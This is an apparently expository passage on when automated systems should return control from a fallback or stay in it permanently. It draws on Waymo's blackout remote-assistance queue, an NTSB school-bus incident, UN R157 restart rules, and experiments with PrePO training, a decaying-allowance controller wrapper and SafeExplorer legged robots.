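More staff would shorten the queue. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, similarly called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

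Waymo's main fix was to reduce the number of requests for confirmation, and the newer insulin pump likewise improved mostly by needing the person less often. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now triggers an internal alert, so the company can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, which gives the cars there more context and lets them cross with fewer checks. One mark can replace hundreds of separate confirmations.

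Public data aren't enough to work out how much automated vehicles still wait for a person. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey questioned seven companies that run automated vehicles, and all seven refused to disclose how often remote workers step in.

### When the person gives the wrong answer

A manual reset also depends on whether the person can tell that the danger has passed. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a supervisor at the city hearing asked how workers in the Philippines could assess conditions in San Francisco during an emergency. Remote workers based nearby can make mistakes too.

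NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The car, which had no passengers, first stopped for the bus, which was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

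The car was right to stop, and it might have stayed there if the remote worker, who had to judge the scene from a distance, had not given it a wrong answer. Waymo describes its remote workers' answers as advice that the driving system can reject, but in this case the system followed it.

Transmission delay was probably not the main problem. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centres and 250 for those abroad, and the bus's signals were on throughout. During the blackout, too, the cars lost minutes waiting in the queue and only fractions of a second to the network.

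Removing the person has its own risks. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some dark intersections, and a car that crosses more decisively still has to recognise an officer. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo recalled its robotaxis in November 2026 to update how they handle closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual control. There is no evidence that the blackout fix caused these problems, but they suggest that a confirmation check is still worth the wait at some intersections.

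### Switching the car off and on again

Some automated cars keep a driver in the seat who can reset the system on the spot. *UN Regulation No. 157* sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer the car and control its speed within a lane. If the system asks the driver to take over and gets no response, it performs a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop.

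Under the regulation's original text, the driver can reactivate the system after such a stop only once a new engine start/run cycle has begun, which in practice means switching the car off and on again. This is a permanent latch with a manual reset, and it applies even if the cause was harmless.

Restarting the car takes seconds and involves no queue, so requiring it does far less harm than an unanswered alarm on a pump. How much a restart shows depends on why the car stopped. If the driver had fallen asleep, it shows that somebody is now awake, but not that the driver will stay awake. Auto GCAS doesn't check even that the pilot is awake before it returns control. If a dirty sensor caused the stop, restarting the car doesn't clean it, and the system has to detect the fault again by itself.

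Regulators have had to clarify what happens to a car's automated system when the engine restarts. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2024) lists a proposal on the conditions for the system to come back on automatically at the start of an engine cycle. In June 2025, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a supplement on the system's status after a restart. If the system came back on automatically, restarting the engine would be the only deliberate step in the reset.

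A further proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt cars from the rule about restarting the engine if their lane keeping is approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving systems. The conditions for returning control to the system would then depend on that regulation.

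## When staying in the fallback does better

In the simulated driving tests, planned return did better than a permanent switch on every track, but a permanent switch did better in training a language model. *Skip What You Can Predict* (Swapnil, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster way to teach models to solve mathematics problems. The model writes answers to a batch of problems, a program checks them, and an *update* then adjusts the model's parameters to make correct answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the time, so it helps to learn as much as possible from each batch.

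PrePO makes two trial updates on a batch and extrapolates from them to estimate where five updates would end up. It then moves the model halfway there (less in some runs) and makes one real update from its new position. Extrapolation corresponds to the learned controller here, since it is fast but can go wrong, and ordinary training without extrapolation is the fallback.

### A training run that reverts for good

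The warning signal is the model's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the possible next words. PrePO takes the signal from an earlier method by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization*. After each step, the training program compares the current entropy *H* with the average μ and standard deviation σ of recent steps:

*Z* = (*H* − μ)/σ.

If the absolute value of *Z* exceeds a threshold, extrapolation stops for the rest of the run. Wang and colleagues reason that sharp changes in entropy mean the model is close to a local optimum. Updates there are mostly noise, so a long step does harm.

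Swapnil and colleagues tested three versions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, over 300 steps. The first extrapolated throughout. The second, an unlatched fallback, stopped extrapolating for one update whenever the signal fired. The third stopped permanently the first time it fired. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved afterwards.

| Benchmark (number of problems) | No reversion | Temporary | Permanent |
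|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 70.60 | 77.20 | 75.40 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 3.33 | 10.00 | 13.33 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 10.00 | 16.67 | 16.67 |
| AMC 2023 (83) | 42.17 | 56.63 | 55.42 |
| Minerva Math (272) | 22.79 | 26.10 | 29.41 |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 37.54 | 39.61 | 43.03 |
| Average | 31.07 | 37.70 | 38.88 |

Reverting clearly helped, but the evidence for making it permanent is much weaker. The permanent version scored higher than the temporary one on three benchmarks, lower on two and the same on one. The average counts every benchmark equally, so a single AIME problem moves it by 0.56 points, and the gap on AIME 2024 is one problem. Over all 1,589 problems, the permanent version solved 802, the temporary one 779 and the version without reversion 707. Swapnil and colleagues report one result per version, and a second set of training runs could easily reverse the 23-problem gap between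 the permanent and temporary versions.

They attribute the gap to chattering. Up to about step 85, successive updates point in nearly the same direction and the extrapolation is accurate. Then the entropy drops, and small prediction errors start to push the model too far. In the temporary version, one ordinary update steadies the model, extrapolation restarts, the next move overshoots, and the signal fires again. The signal fired more than 130 times in the run. If it first fired between steps 82 and 88, as in other runs with similar settings, it fired on about 60% of the remaining steps.

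Switching itself also does harm. According to Swapnil and colleagues, the constant stopping and starting disturbs the training program's running averages of past updates. They compared only a one-update pause, the shortest possible, with a permanent one. A dwell time of, say, 20 steps might have done as well as either.

Wang and colleagues had also tried fading the extrapolation out gradually, and found little difference from stopping it abruptly. Whether extrapolation ends seems to matter more than how it ends.

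### How far a training run resembles a machine

The parts correspond well enough, with the entropy signal serving as the decision module. But a training run has no danger comparable to a collision. A bad update lowers the model's score, and engineers can go back to a saved copy. The fallback doesn't have to rescue the model, because an ordinary update is a reasonable next step from almost any state. Stopping extrapolation also cut the computing needed for updates to a third.

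The biggest difference is that training moves in one direction. Entropy tends to fall as the model improves, and the model doesn't return to the early phase in which extrapolation worked. By contrast, a car that has trouble on a wet bend will be on a dry road a minute later.

The experiment meets the simple model's condition for a permanent latch because the first trigger predicted many more. PrePO had no triggers for 80 steps, and then probably one on more than half of all steps. The experiment provides little evidence about machines whose triggers come from temporary conditions.

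### An allowance that shrinks to nothing

The policy wrapper of Malaniya and colleagues also ends up permanently in its fallback, but without any event that triggers the change. One of the learned controller's two routes to control is a random draw, which at step *t* succeeds with probability

*p* × λᵗ,

where *p* is the starting value and λ is a number below 1. Over an endless run, the draw allows at most *p*/(1 − λ) steps on average.

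The choice of λ makes a large difference. The table uses two of the settings from a test in which a cart must swing a pole upright, with *p* = 1. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, or 20 seconds.

| | λ = 0.99 | λ = 0.9984 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance at step 100 | 37% | 85% |
| Chance at step 500 | 0.7% | 45% |
| Chance at step 1,000 | 0.004% | 20% |
| Average steps allowed in the run | 100 | 500 |
| Average steps allowed in an endless run | 100 | 625 |

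The guarantee concerns reaching a goal, such as the pole standing upright with the cart near the centre. Suppose that the fallback, started from any state at all, satisfies

P(distance to the goal → 0) ≥ 1 − ε,

meaning that it eventually reaches the goal with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Then the combined system satisfies the same inequality with the same ε. The proof is short. Both of the learned controller's routes to control run out, so there is some last step at which it acts. From then on the fallback drives, starting from wherever the learned controller left the system, and its own guarantee covers that state.

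The proof's guarantee has no deadline, and it holds only if the fallback works from every state the learned controller might leave the system in.

#### Where the combination beat both controllers

Malaniya and colleagues tested the wrapper on four simulated machines: a pendulum, the cart and pole, an underwater vehicle, and a robot that can collect a moving treasure on its way to a goal. They used learned controllers from early, middle and late in training, with six settings of the allowance. The table gives average rewards (closer to zero is better) for three of the machines, using the best learned controllers and an allowance of about 10% of the run.

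| Machine | Learned controller alone | Fallback alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −341 | −373 | −203 |
| Cart and pole | −625 | −763 | −481 |
| Underwater vehicle | −539 | −660 | −498 |

The combined system reached the goal in all 100 tests on each machine. The learned controller alone reached it in 77 tests on the pendulum and 92 with the cart. A learned controller that is quick at the start but unreliable at the end combines well with a slow fallback that always reaches the goal. Across all four machines and six settings, the combination was significantly better than both controllers in 9 of 24 cases. Its lead over the learned controller with the cart, shown in the table, was not significant, and on the treasure robot it was not significantly better than the learned controller at any setting.

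With the poorly trained controllers, by contrast, the combination did significantly worse than the fallback alone in 15 of the 24 cases and better in one. The underwater vehicle scored −1,889 with the 10% allowance and −660 with the fallback alone. It still reached its goal every time, so the guarantee held despite the lower score.

The missing deadline also affected the test results. On the pendulum with a poorly trained controller, the success rate fell to 72% with an allowance of 50% of the run, and to 2% with an allowance of 95%. The fallback would have succeeded eventually, but the test ended after 200 steps.

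### A fallback that often fails

Many fallbacks don't have a guarantee that holds from every state. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, measured what happens when the fallback is unreliable. They trained simulated legged robots to move, with a recovery controller that takes over when the robot leaves a safe region around its upright posture and returns control when the robot re-enters it. They call this controller a permanent fallback because it stays available, but it doesn't latch.

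One of the robots, Walker2D, has two legs and falls easily. Daneshmand and colleagues first screened three recovery controllers by starting each from 200 states in which an unassisted robot had just left the safe region. Without intervention, the robot fell within about 20 steps in 88–97% of these cases. The best controller brought it back 97% of the time, and the other two 72% and 58%. They then trained the robot for 8 million steps with each controller.

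| Recovery controller | Falls | Steps per fall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37,954 | 211 | 848 |
| Succeeds 97% of the time | 9,634 | 830 | 636 |
| Succeeds 72% of the time | 120,080 | 67 | 29 |
| Succeeds 58% of the time | 115,608 | 69 | 30 |

The best of the three recovery controllers cut falls by a factor of 3.94 but reduced the reward by a quarter. The other two caused about three times as many falls as using no recovery controller.

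A 72% chance of rescue is a great improvement for a robot that is about to fall anyway, but the rescued robot goes back to the same learner, which soon leaves the region again. If every fall in training was a failed rescue, and rescues failed as often as in the screening, then the recovery controller took over about once every 19 to 29 steps. To last the 211 steps that an unassisted robot averages between falls, the robot would need about nine successful rescues in a row. The chance of that is 76% if each rescue has a 97% chance of success, but 5% if each has a 72% chance.

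On this rough estimate, the recovery controller has to succeed about 89% of the time to do as well as having none. The estimate is incomplete, because by it the 58% controller should have done clearly worse than the 72% one, and it didn't. Both controllers also kept the robots from learning much. Rewards near 30 mean that the robots hardly learned to walk, so they kept needing rescue, while the unassisted robot learned and fell less often.

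The success rate a fallback needs depends on how often it has to act. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the recovery controller succeeded only 70% to 91% of the time, but training with the full SafeExplorer method led to 866 falls, compared with 37,600 without a recovery controller. The method trains the learner to imitate the recovery controller's actions from successful rescues, and by the end of training the robot almost never left the safe region. Two older methods that used the same recovery controller without this step had over 50,000 falls each. The 43-fold reduction from 37,600 falls to 866 excludes falls from training the recovery controller. If those are counted against a single training run, the reduction is only twofold.

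A good fallback also has to take over in time. On Walker2D, the 97% controller made little difference when the trigger was badly scaled, because the robot could collapse downwards without setting off the switch.

#### What this means for latching

A latch replaces many rescues with one, and then depends on the fallback for everything that follows. Let *q* be the chance that a takeover fails, *n* the number of takeovers the rest of the task would need with automatic return, and *r* the chance that a latched fallback fails later, after a successful takeover. If takeovers are independent, the chance of failure is

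- 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ with automatic return
- *q* + (1 − *q*)*r* with a permanent latch.

With *q* at 3% and *n* at 9, automatic return fails 24% of the time, and the latch is safer if *r* is below about 22%. With *q* at 0.1%, automatic return fails only 0.9% of the time, and the latch is safer only if *r* is below about 0.8%.

So an unreliable takeover is a reason to latch, provided the fallback is dependable once it has control. In the driving tests, the autopilot was not dependable on the suburban track, where it never finished the route although *r* was 100%. No return rule removes the risk of the first takeover. With the 72% controller, 28% of first rescues fail whether or not the fallback latches.

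Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring the success rate before any training, from states like those in which the fallback will take over. The recovery controller's score in its own training didn't predict how well it would do. The same check would suit a latched design, but the test should run for as long as the latch might last, since the fallback has to keep the system in the safe region after returning it there.

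### Conditions that favour a permanent switch

The first condition is that the trigger marks a lasting change. PrePO's signal marked one. A broken sensor or a bug is also a lasting change, which is why the original Simplex designs could leave a failed program switched off. Most triggers on a road or a sidewalk don't show whether the change is lasting, so finding out takes a few quick returns to the learned system or an inspection.

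A permanent switch also makes sense when the fallback is nearly as good as the learned controller. In the simple model, raising the value of a fallback step from 0.3 to 0.95 of a learned step lowers the harm per trigger at which automatic return stops being worthwhile from 700 steps of reward to 50. PrePO comes close to this case, since in a longer run on the same model ordinary training alone scored 37.62 and PrePO scored 40.34. A poorly trained controller can do worse than the fallback, as it did for the underwater vehicle, and then it shouldn't have been in charge. The comparison has to cover the rest of the task, including parts where the fallback might fail.

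The third condition, that little of the task remains, is weaker than it looks. A short remainder limits how much performance a latch can lose, but it also limits how many more triggers an early return can cause, and in the simple model the two effects cancel. The condition does matter when each return involves a fixed loss, such as an inspection. If an inspection loses as much performance as 200 steps of learned control provide, and each step after the return gains 0.7, as in the original model, returning is worthwhile only if more than about 286 steps remain.

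Staying in the fallback also helps when the fallback needs a certain amount of time to finish, as it did with the pendulum. Suppose a drone has 60 seconds of battery left and its fallback needs 50 seconds to land. The learned controller could run for at most 10 more seconds, and switching back to the fallback late would use up that reserve, so keeping the fallback in charge gives up almost nothing.
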